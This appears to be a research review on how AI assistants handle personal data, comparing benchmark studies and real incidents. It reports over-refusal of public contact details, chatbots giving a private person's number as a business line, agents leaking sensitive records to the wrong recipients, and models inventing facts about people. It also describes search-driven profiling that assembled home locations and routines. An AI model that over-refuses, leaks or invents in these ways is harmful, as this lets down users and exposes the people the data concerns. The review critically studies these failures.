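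People disagree about whether a model should help with work emails. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes a system for checking whether models comply with the law. In one worked example, a user asks for the work email and direct phone number of an invented human resources director. The model gives the usual format for company email addresses, works out the director's probable address and suggests calling the switchboard. The system scores this reply zero out of four, on the grounds that the model inferred contact details, combined identifiers, reused the information in the question for a new purpose and gave no warning about European data protection law.

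That verdict is hard to reconcile with contextual integrity. People outside a company routinely write to its human resources director at work, and a switchboard exists to put callers through. The best objection to the reply is that the address was a guess, so a user might send a job application containing their personal history to the wrong person. The academic's address didn't have this problem because the academic had published it. A developer whose model had to satisfy this checking system would have good reason to train it to refuse all requests for work email addresses, which would produce more refusals like Claude's.

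### When a private number becomes a business contact

In August 2026, a Spanish engineer began to receive messages from people who thought his number belonged to a business. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, describes at least eight such calls and messages by October. An angry customer of an online pharmacy wanted a refund and sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave the engineer's number as the pharmacy's. Others wanted a used mountain bike, asked about an order of mangoes, or wanted to know where to take a car for cleaning. Where the engineer could trace the source, it was usually Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given the number to a man looking for work as a cook.

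Nobody has established why this number kept appearing. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) summarises the proposed explanations. Google said the model might have hallucinated it. The engineer has had the number only since 2021 and suspects that a business used it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have appeared on commercial web pages that ended up in the training data. José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, suggests that a model could have generated it without a source, because models do not choose digits perfectly at random and some combinations can recur. An ordinary web search for the number found no results, which fits Hernández-Orallo's idea slightly better but does not rule out an old page that has since disappeared.

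Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* (2026), a Slovenian translation of an article by Eileen Guo for MIT Technology Review, describes a similar case from Israel. In March 2026 a stranger contacted a software developer for help with a payment app. Gemini had given the developer's number as the app's customer service line, although the company offers no help on WhatsApp, where Gemini said the line was. The developer searched for his number and found that someone had posted it on a local question-and-answer site in 2015. When he asked Gemini the same question, it gave him someone else's number.

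The users in these cases wanted to reach a business, and the norm plainly allows an assistant to give out a pharmacy's phone number. None of them had asked about a person, and the model's reply treated the number as a company's public contact, so the model had no privacy request to refuse and neither hypothesis about refusals applies. A filter that blocked every phone number would have protected the engineer, but it would also have withheld the numbers of real pharmacies. Checking each number against the business's own website would be a better safeguard. Whether a wrong detail of this kind breaches the engineer's privacy is a separate question.

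The mistake also exposed a woman who believed she was writing to a clinic. She sent the engineer a message about a gynaecological laser treatment from an account with her name and photograph. She was both the sender and the subject, and she had chosen to share the information with a clinic, but the model's error changed the recipient. This is the clearest case here of health information reaching the wrong person, and no rule about refusing health questions could have prevented it, because the model had got a phone number wrong.

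Guo's article also describes one direct request. In April 2026, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who was experimenting with Gemini got it to reveal a colleague's private phone number. If the colleague had not made the number public, the disclosure was improper, and refusing by data type would have prevented it.

It is impossible to say how common such incidents are. The article quotes DeleteMe, a company that charges to remove people's data from the internet, as saying that its customers' enquiries about generative AI rose by 400% in seven months, to several thousand. ChatGPT accounted for 55% of them, Gemini for 20% and Claude for 15%. These figures reflect worry among DeleteMe's customers, which the company benefits from, and the shares may reflect how many people use each product.

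In the cases about contact details, the sender was always a chatbot and the recipient was always someone the chatbot could not identify. The table compares the other three features.

| Case | Subject | Information type | How it became available | Error | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 withholds the health service's email (2023) | Public body | Contact email | Published for enquiries | Over-refusal | Refusal by topic |
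| Claude withholds an academic's email (2026) | Academic at work | Contact email | Printed in the academic's papers | Over-refusal, unless Claude did not know it | Refusal by topic |
| Grok gives home addresses (2025) | Private people | Home address | Partly from data brokers | Improper disclosure | Neither, no effective rule |
| ChatGPT gives Novak's old details (2026) | Journalist | Phone number, home address | A PDF of a records request | Probably improper disclosure | Neither |
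| Gemini withholds Novak's phone number but offers his emails (2026) | Journalist | Phone number, emails | He had published the emails | None clear | Either |
| Gemini gives an engineer's number for a pharmacy (2026) | A business, as far as the reply shows | Phone number | Unknown | Factual error | Neither, no request about a person |

The over-refusals fit the topic hypothesis, but most of the disclosures fit neither that hypothesis nor the hypothesis that models follow norms. No case clearly requires the norm hypothesis, partly because none of the tests gave the chatbot a believable reason to treat one recipient differently from another. The tests were therefore unlikely to detect a model that did follow norms.

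### When the model can search the web

A model without web access can only repeat or distort what it learned in training, which for most private people is very little. With a search tool, it can gather facts from many pages and combine them. The decision to refuse then depends on whether the model should compile a profile of the person, rather than whether it should repeat a particular fact.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals with and without search. The researchers asked several models to profile 30 computer scientists who had consented to the study, given only each person's name and main affiliation. People then checked the facts the models returned.

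| Model | Refused without search | Refused with search | Facts correct without search | Facts correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (also reasoning, when searching) | 70% | 0% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models lack the safeguards to refuse such requests once they can search, but their figures support a narrower claim. They counted any run in which a model declined to answer as a refusal, and a model with no information about an obscure academic may decline for that reason alone. Some of the refusals without search were therefore probably due to missing information, and these would disappear once the model could search. The sample is also small, and zero refusals in 30 attempts is compatible with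 a true refusal rate of up to about 10%. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

A model could refuse rarely and still reveal little. Without search, GPT-4o answered for 27 of the 30 people and made about four claims about each, none of them correct. Even with search, most models returned claims that were largely false or not clearly about the right person. An academic with a common name might find these mistakes more troublesome than an accurate profile.

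The researchers also built their own system to audit how much a determined stranger could find. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it returned about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, in about 21 minutes and for less than three dollars. With GPT-4o, it returned 70 facts, 92% correct, in about five minutes, though GPT-4o refused in 30% of cases. Human experts took 18 minutes and found only 15 facts, all correct. The people in this trial were academics, who were easy to research because universities and publishers put so much about them online. But in a second trial, with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, the system used GPT-4.1 and never refused. It found about 68 valid facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92% of its facts accurate.

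By compiling scattered public posts, the system worked out one volunteer's weekly travel routine, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy the person was. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single page contained any of those facts.

In this flow, the subject is the volunteer and the sender is the system that wrote the profile. The volunteer had posted about cafés and restaurants for people who share a hobby, but the recipient is now a stranger who wants to know where the volunteer lives. The information type has also changed, from restaurant reviews to a home location and a weekly schedule. A model that checks each item for sensitive content would allow every review, since the harm is visible only in the finished profile. Refusing by topic therefore fails here, as it does when the former partner asks when Anna's appointment ends, because the pieces sound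 harmless.

When Chen and colleagues instructed four models to refuse privacy-related tasks, three still refused nothing. The fourth, GPT-4o, refused about 7% of requests in one part of the work and none elsewhere. The researchers conclude that such an instruction does not protect people once a request no longer looks like a direct question about someone. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis that refusals depend on how a request sounds, although the researchers wrote the instruction themselves, and a developer's training might work better.

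Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 profile requests in its "deep research" mode, in which a model spends several minutes searching and writes a long report. With ordinary search and reasoning, it refused none, though the people and starting information were the same. Google had probably put a safeguard in only the first mode. The difference could be defended if a long dossier is more dangerous than a short answer, but Gemini's short answers still contained about 17 claims per person, nearly all wrong.

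It is also unclear how many of these requests a model should refuse. Someone who asks about a computer scientist may be choosing a supervisor or preparing to introduce a speaker, and the scientist's university wants people to find a list of publications and past jobs. The study had no separate group of requests that a model should answer. A fairer test would ask for a professional biography and for a guess at the same person's home address, and count the errors on each.

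Public opinion gives only partial guidance. Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate how invasive various discoveries would be if a stranger made them. Respondents rated facts stated outright as the least invasive, facts inferred from one source as more invasive, and conclusions assembled from several sources as the most invasive. But they disagreed about whether investigating someone's public information violates privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". People seem to agree more about which discoveries are disturbing than about whether a stranger may investigate someone in the first place.

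## Do assistants keep the personal details they hold in the right hands?

An assistant that works with its user's email, calendar and files can often see who it is writing to, unlike a chat assistant answering a stranger's question. Researchers have measured behavior in this setting far more thoroughly than refusals about named people. When the assistant fails, it typically does what its user asked but includes a detail it should have left out.

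### Judging a disclosure and making it

Two early benchmarks found that models could recognise an improper disclosure and still make it. Hussain reports that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information about 39% of the time in ConfAIde (2023). PrivacyLens (2024) asked models about a disclosure and also had them act as agents with tools such as email. The models' answers did not reliably predict their actions, and leading models leaked private information in more than a quarter of interactions.

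Those models are long obsolete, and PrivacyLens contained only disclosures that a model should avoid. Wang and Zhang (2026) made the comparison in *MPCI-Bench* with 1,026 matched pairs. Each pair puts the same photograph in two stories, one in which the assistant may send it and one in which it should not. For example, an event photographer may send a picture of someone in traditional dress to a cultural archive, but should not send it to an employer screening that person for a job. Wang and Zhang asked models whether sending the picture was appropriate and, separately, had them finish the task.

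| Model | Judged proper sharing acceptable | Judged improper sharing acceptable | Shared when proper | Shared when improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 10% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 16% | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96% | 15% | 97% | 92% |

(The figures for improper sharing judged acceptable follow from the precision and recall that Wang and Zhang report.)

GPT-4o was 77 percentage points more likely to approve of sharing when it was proper than when it was not, but only 8 points more likely to share. For GPT-5, the gap was 80 points in its judgements and 35 in its actions. Each test of action began just before the last step, with the photograph already found and useful for the task, which probably made sending it the obvious way to finish. That may have inflated the leaks, but it applied equally whether sharing was proper or not, so it doesn't explain why the models distinguished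 the two cases so much better when asked to judge them. Most of the leaks happened because the model attached the file, which it can do without putting the sensitive fact into words.

### Agents at work

Office tasks are harder because the material a recipient needs is mixed with material they should not get. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes 125 such tasks. In each one, the agent could retrieve four items that the recipient needed and four sensitive items that it should withhold. Much of the sensitive material was company business, such as contracts and budgets, but it also included staff records, patients' data and personal messages about family or health. The table gives results for five of the nine models. The last column averages the share of needed items passed on and the share of sensitive items withheld.

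| Model | Tasks with any improper disclosure | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items passed on | Two-sided average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 6% | 53% | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 9% | 87% | 89 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 11% | 93% | 91 |
| Kimi-K2 | 31% | 15% | 96% | 91 |
| Grok-3 | 51% | 27% | 95% | 84 |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least, so it would have ranked first on a test that counted only leaks, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipients needed. Models that passed on more of the needed items also tended to leak more.

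GPT-5 disclosed something improper in 36% of tasks addressed to a superior, 24% of those addressed to a subordinate and 17% of those addressed to someone outside the company. This seems to reflect a rough sense that outsiders should get less information, although the tasks in each group also differed in content. The models were much worse at judging which information was appropriate for which role. Fu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reveals its own side's walk-away price during a negotiation.

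Ordinary instructions from the user could increase leaks. GPT-5 leaked more when the user said the task was important and asked it to be thorough. When the user also listed places to look, the share of tasks with an improper disclosure nearly doubled, and GPT-5 passed on slightly less of what the recipient needed. More reasoning before acting helped only a little. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller models overlooking sensitive details in long documents.

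CIMemories, a benchmark presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, had found the opposite, with larger models committing fewer violations. It tests assistants that remember their users by pairing invented user profiles with tasks and checking whether a model shares each attribute only where it belongs. According to Hussain, models often disclosed sensitive attributes in the wrong task. The profiles consist of short facts, not long documents in which a small model could miss details, which may explain why the two benchmarks' results on size differ.

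All nine models in CI-Work are now old. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones with AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in working copies of applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check and sent the manager details from it. The researchers tested twelve combinations of eight models and four agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, and ran every task five times. The table shows nine of these combinations.

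| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95% | 37% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 97% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 97% | 45% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 94% | 49% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95% | 79% | 96% |
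| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99% | 94% | 98% |

These rates do not estimate how often agents leak in daily use, because the researchers wrote instructions that encourage an agent to include too much, for example by asking for a briefing that makes sense on its own. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. This selection may also raise the leak rates of models that resemble GPT-5.6 Sol, such as GPT-6 Astra. The comparison between agents is more informative than the rates. Claude Opus 5 completed about as many tasks as Kimi K3 and leaked in far fewer, so an agent can withhold what the recipient should not see and still be useful. The framework also made an 11-point difference for Claude Opus 5.

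How often agents leaked information depended heavily on its type. Guo and colleagues found that the twelve agents leaked, on average, 85% of the personal preferences they should have protected and 77% of the booking details, but only 29% of Social Security numbers and 17% of credit card details. Agents also broke laws on health and disability records less often than they broke FERPA, the American law on school records, or the general provisions of European data protection law. In every case, the task could be done without the protected detail and the recipient should not have received it. An agent that followed the norm would have protected preferences as reliably as card numbers, so the difference is evidence that the agents were reacting to the type of data.

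Some of the difference may come from the labels. A language model judged which disclosures were inappropriate, using the text of the relevant law as a reference, and had to give the same answer in the role of each of Westin's three privacy types. This agreement adds less assurance than it seems to, because Martin and Nissenbaum found that real people of all three types largely agree. Many people would also mind a leaked seat preference much less than a leaked card number. But weaker norms about preferences could hardly explain a gap of nearly 70 points when the labels treat both disclosures as forbidden.

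Of all the applications, the calendar had the highest average rate of leaks as a source. Anna's appointment with an oncologist would be there.

### Details about other people

A contact list, a group photograph or the notes of a meeting belongs to the user in one sense, but it also reveals things about everyone in it. For IDP-Bench, Hussain wrote 97 scenarios of this kind and used them to test eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each scenario has a main subject and at least one secondary subject, who has not agreed to the sharing and may not know about it.

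Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the data concerned several people, but they were worse at identifying the secondary subjects. Only the largest Llama model reached 80% on that task, and the other seven scored no higher than about 74%. An assistant that is supposed to protect Anna when her sister is the user can't weigh Anna's interests if it hasn't identified her as one of the people the data concerns.

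The two largest Qwen models gave the right answer on whether to share in 91% to 96% of cases, although they had identified the secondary subjects in only 61% to 73%. Hussain suggests that large models can reach the correct conclusion without working out every detail. But sharing was wrong in every scenario, so a model could get full marks by objecting to any sharing of personal data, without understanding whom it was protecting. IDP-Bench also tests only judgement, and the evidence from photographs suggests that a good score would be a poor guide to what the same model does with a contact list.

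### The wrong person and a real need

Someone who wants a private detail can ask again, offer reasons and insist. Ebead and colleagues simulated this in November 2026, with one model playing both the holder of the detail and the person asking for it. The four situations match those in the earlier requests for a buyer's address. They vary whether something calls for the information and whether the asker is the right person to receive it.

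The researchers wrote 36 scenarios, nine for each situation, about bank account numbers, home addresses and national identity numbers. They ran each scenario three times per setting, so each cell below covers 27 conversations. It shows how often the holder acted correctly, by sharing in the fourth situation and withholding in the other three. The last column averages the share of improper requests declined and the share of proper requests answered.

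| Holder | Not needed, asker has no relevant role | Not needed, asker has a relevant job elsewhere | Needed, but wrong person | Needed, right person | Two-sided average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (baseline) | 100% | 93% | 41% | 100% | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81% | 78% | 56% | 100% | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 78% | 52% | 100% | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 78% | 33% | 100% | 80 |
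| Gemini 2.5 Flash, trusting character | 48% | 11% | 37% | 100% | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sceptical character | 100% | 89% | 56% | 81% | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, weighing consequences | 85% | 44% | 37% | 100% | 78 |

The baseline behaves much like a simple rule of sharing whatever the matter at hand requires. That rule would score 100% in every situation except the third, where it would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41% there, so who was asking affected its answers, but not enough. In the refund scenario, the holder gave a fellow student the full account number in seven of nine conversations, whether the billing office's need was presented plainly, with citations to regulations, or with a warning that the refund could not go ahead without the details.

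The type of information may have mattered too. In the third situation, the baseline holders gave the wrong person a home address in eight of nine conversations and an identity number in two. But each of these figures rests on three scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave out identity numbers more often than home addresses. Comparisons between models are also uncertain because the asker changes along with the holder, so Llama 4 Maverick may have scored badly partly because it was good at asking for the information.

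Ebead and colleagues also ran a few conversations about marital status, which is closer to family and relationships. Holders never revealed it unprompted, but they revealed it to the wrong person in all three conversations where something prompted them to. In one of these, an employee had asked her company's benefits desk for an estimate, and a colleague asked which marital status she had given. She said that she was married. The scoring treats this as a violation, but most people would probably call it small talk, since a norm about bank details does not apply to everything else a form asks for.

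Repeated requests could get the holder of personal details to disclose them. In one conversation, a swindler posing as an immigration official asked an applicant for her Social Security number. She asked for proof and explanations in six messages, then gave him the number in the seventh. A test that scored only her first reply would have recorded a correct refusal.

The sceptical character withheld details from the wrong person more often, but also refused some of the right people. In a separate abstract, Ebead and colleagues concluded that changing the characters, their way of deciding or the model never fixed both problems at once. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to take part. It described the scenarios as attempts to obtain personal information, even when a university employee needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. The researchers rightly left these refusals out of the scores, because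 declining to write a scene is different from withholding bank details. Still, the model responded in much the same way to all four situations, as it would if it were reacting to how a request looks.

### What do assistants tell the account holder?

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, posing as two invented people. They mentioned up to 83 personal attributes of each person during ordinary tasks, or pasted them in with text containing phrases like "remember this". Then they tried to retrieve the attributes from the same account. After ordinary conversations, with the chat history deleted, ChatGPT had stored 81% of the attributes and Claude 31%.

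The refusal counts cover only higher-pressure prompts, such as a demand for just the requested detail within 60 seconds. Explicit policy refusals were most common for identifiers, such as passport and Social Security numbers (31.3%), and rare for preferences (4.8%). Gemini gave such refusals most often (27.5%) and Replika hardly ever (2.5%).

Gemini was the only one of the five that would send emails by itself, so the researchers also checked what its emails contained. They counted an attribute as leaked if it reached the recipient without having come up in the current conversation. By this measure, Gemini leaked attributes 31.9% of the time, and it leaked 59 of the 83 at least once. The rate for identifiers was only 10%. The leaked details included an emergency procedure after a miscarriage, blackouts from drinking, and a family's rejection of someone who had come out as gay.

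These are the details Gemini should have held back first if it had been reacting to sensitive-sounding topics. It seems instead to have focused on protecting numbers and documents. This pattern isn't general, since the agents in AgentCIScope did protect medical details better than preferences, but both studies found the strongest protection for the kind of data a thief could use.

#### Is it a leak to tell people about themselves?

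Except in the email test, the information went to the person it was about. Suppose Anna mentions her cancer while drafting a letter to her insurer, and a month later asks the assistant what it knows about her health. If it tells her, nobody learns anything new, and she may well think this is what the memory feature is for. Jarin and colleagues nevertheless count any reply that contains the stored detail as a disclosure or leak. Some of their prompts set tasks the assistant could not complete without the detail, so using it was the helpful and proper response. Some refusals that look like good protection are therefore over-refusals.

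A refusal would be right if someone other than the account's owner were asking. People share accounts and leave phones unlocked, and an urgent demand for a passport number seems more likely to come from a thief than from the passport's owner. With all memory switched on, assistants gave the stored detail in response to 27.5% of plain questions, but only 12.2% of prompts that combined claims of ownership or authority with urgency. That difference is consistent with reasonable caution about impostors. Refusing identifiers more often than preferences could also be reasonable when the assistant can't be sure who is asking, since an impostor could do more damage with a passport number than with a favourite film. The gap between 31.3% and 4.8% therefore shows that refusals depended on the data type, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to.

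The terms on which the company holds the information also matter. The researchers deleted the chat histories and stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. When asked directly about details first mentioned in ordinary conversation, ChatGPT still revealed them in 26.7% of its replies, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none. Here a revealing reply is evidence of a breach, because the user had withdrawn the information and the company apparently still had it. But the breach is the company's keeping of the detail, so an assistant that refused to answer would have looked better in the audit even if its maker still held the data.

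Refusals could also hide what an assistant has stored about its users. On average, the products' memory pages listed fewer attributes than direct questions revealed, a difference of 21 percentage points, so asking the assistant was often the only way to find out what it had stored. If Gemini refuses to tell Anna whether it has kept her passport number, she doesn't know whether there is anything to delete.

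It is much more reasonable to call the email results leaks, since a third party received the details. But the count includes every stored detail that reached the recipient, so it would include a home address sent to someone delivering a parcel. Few emails probably need to mention a miscarriage. To measure the less obvious cases properly, researchers would have to give the same assistant the same stored details and vary the recipient (the account holder, a doctor's receptionist, a landlord or a colleague) and the reason for sharing. The audit did not make this comparison, so it shows what the products kept and shared more clearly than whether they followed privacy norms.

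### Does the failure lie in knowing or in acting?

Either an assistant that sends the wrong detail doesn't know the norm, or it knows and fails to apply it. The researchers behind *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* looked for the knowledge inside four small open models. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, **h**. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those numbers and estimates

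P(acceptable) = σ(**w** · **h** + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability, and the training sets the weights **w** and the constant b. Their examples came in pairs. In one, a doctor discusses a patient's depression with a specialist to plan treatment. In its counterpart, the doctor chats about it with friends at a dinner party.

A probe is usually scored by the chance that it rates a random acceptable case above a random unacceptable one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes were almost perfect on the researchers' own examples and scored up to 0.84 on cases from ConfAIde. Yet the same models leaked private information in 24% to 39% of 270 ConfAIde scenarios about keeping a confidence. Llama 3.1 8B also leaked in 42.5% of 200 role-plays. Half of those called for sharing, so its rate in the other half may have been much higher. The researchers conclude that the models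 contain the knowledge but don't use it.

Their evidence supports a weaker claim. A probe can do well on examples built from templates by picking up on words like "dinner party", and the drop to 0.84 on ConfAIde suggests that some of this happened. The researchers also took their readings at the end of a prompt that described a practice and finished with the words "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is". In the role-plays, by contrast, a colleague asks over lunch why Alex has been away so much. The readings show that a model can work out the norm when someone raises the question of privacy, but not that it had done so when it told the colleague about Alex.

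The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to see whether their behaviour changed. Pushing it along the directions for information type, recipient and transmission principle together cut Llama's leaks in the role-plays to 5% or less, so these directions have some influence on what a model says. But on ConfAIde, pushing along any one of them alone raised leaks from 24% to more than 50%, which is surprising if each direction represents knowledge that the model simply fails to use.

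A third possibility is that the model's reasoning never addresses whether sharing the information is appropriate. The simulation offers some support for this. By default, the holders considered what kind of situation they were in, what kind of person they were, and what such a person would do. In one conversation about an irrigation system, a farmer who reasoned this way wondered why a consultant needed his tax number and did not share it. In another version, the farmer listed his options, chose the one that best served his goal, and handed over the number as "the most efficient path forward". Across all the conversations in which the asker had a relevant job elsewhere but nothing called for the information, switching to weighing consequences raised disclosures from 2 in 27 to 15 in 27. Both versions used the same model, so its knowledge of the norm is very unlikely to have changed.

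Where a real process needed the information, though, how the model decided made almost no difference, with disclosures going from 16 to 17. Thinking about the situation doesn't help much if the model concludes that it calls for sharing and overlooks that the wrong person is asking. This could be a gap in knowledge, like the failure to identify secondary subjects in IDP-Bench. The scores can't show whether it is, because they record only whether a holder shared or withheld. The researchers also saved the holders' reasoning, which might show whether the holders noticed that the wrong person was asking. A more direct test would be to show the same models the finished conversations and ask whether the holder should have answered. If they condemned the disclosures they had just made, as GPT-4o did with photographs, teaching them more about privacy norms would probably change little, and developers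 would do better to make the model check the recipient before it sends anything.

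## Why does one model refuse some personal questions and invent answers to others?

An assistant may refuse to say whether Anna has cancer but, in the same conversation, make up a date for her birthday. The replies don't seem equally cautious, but both make sense if a reply depends on two separate decisions. The permission check determines whether the model should answer, and the knowledge check determines whether it knows the answer.

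| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The request passes the permission check | True answer | Abstention if the knowledge check works, invention if it fails |
| The request fails the permission check | Policy refusal that withholds a fact | Policy refusal with no fact to withhold |

A model invents an answer when the request passes the permission check and the knowledge check fails to detect that the model lacks the fact. A question about Anna's birthday will usually pass the permission check because it sounds harmless. The date is almost certainly not in the model's training data, so if the model can't search the web, only the knowledge check can prevent a made-up answer. The question about cancer is refused at the permission check, so the response doesn't reveal that the model lacks that fact too.

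When a model refuses by topic, most of the details it invents will therefore be harmless-sounding ones, such as schools, hobbies and job titles. If a developer fixes over-refusal without improving the knowledge check, the model may also just invent answers to the questions it used to refuse. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o without web search seldom refused to profile the computer scientists, but none of its claims about them was correct.

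The table only sorts replies. It doesn't show that a model contains two separate mechanisms, or that it uses them in this order.

### Why models make up birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

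Those models are old, but the explanation doesn't depend on a particular model. It starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would still produce some. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any model that writes can also judge, because it gives every possible statement a probability. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that

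error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at that cut-off, meaning how far its probabilities there differ from the frequencies in the text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small because a badly calibrated model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

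You can't work out a birthday from a name, so a model that has never seen Anna's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones. It therefore misclassifies about half the test statements. Twice one half is 1, and the subtracted fraction is tiny because 364 dates are wrong for every one that is right. Nearly every date the model writes will therefore be wrong. Spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns that a model can learn, and models rarely misspell words.

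How often this happens depends on how many birthdays the training text leaves out, which the researchers estimate with a method from Alan Turing. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday it gives only once. So many single mentions suggest that the text covers only part of a large population, and that about 200 of the next 1,000 mentions would probably concern someone new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if it perfectly remembers the ones it saw.

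Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had proved an earlier version of this result that left out questions and "I don't know" replies. The newer version includes both:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of facts seen once, w is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2, w = 364, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9 and the formula guarantees nothing.

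Einstein's birthday appears many times in a model's training data, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. The people with the strongest claim to privacy are therefore often the ones a model has the least information about. Unless the model abstains, it is especially likely to invent an answer to a harmless-sounding question about them.

The theory is also limited because Kalai and colleagues judge an answer only from the question and reply, which they acknowledge leaves out what the user had in mind. This matters for questions about people because different people can share a name. If a user asks for Anna Smith's birthday, a model could give the correct date for a different Anna Smith.

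### Why does later training not stop the guessing?

The proof applies to models that have only been through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered only from a fixed list, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent anything. Developers could in principle train an assistant to behave more like that, but the researchers argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages it.

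Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore earns, on average, a score equal to its probability of being right. Even a random guess at Anna's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with made-up information.

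They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how sure it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Better choice with the penalty |
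|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | Abstain |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. Without a penalty, the second model scores 64 points and the first scores 60. With the 3-point penalty, the second model loses 108 points for its 36 wrong answers and ends at −44, while the first still has 60. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, recommends the same kind of scoring.

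The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns tests. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of any real assistant's guessing comes from developers' pursuit of high scores, and they cite research in which later training reduced some kinds of invention. But they also reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it.

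If they are right, training has opposite effects on the two checks. A model scores well for declining a question about someone's illness, because the graders expect a refusal, but gets no credit for answering "I don't know" to a factual question. A model trained this way would refuse to discuss Anna's cancer but guess her birthday.

A penalty for wrong answers would improve only the knowledge check. An assistant that correctly told Anna's employer about her diagnosis would still get full marks. The penalty also ignores how much a mistake harms the person, although Anna could lose a job over a false diagnosis but probably not over a wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the use. Web search supplies some missing facts, but scoring without a penalty still rewards a guess when the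 search finds nothing.

### What happens when a name is half familiar?

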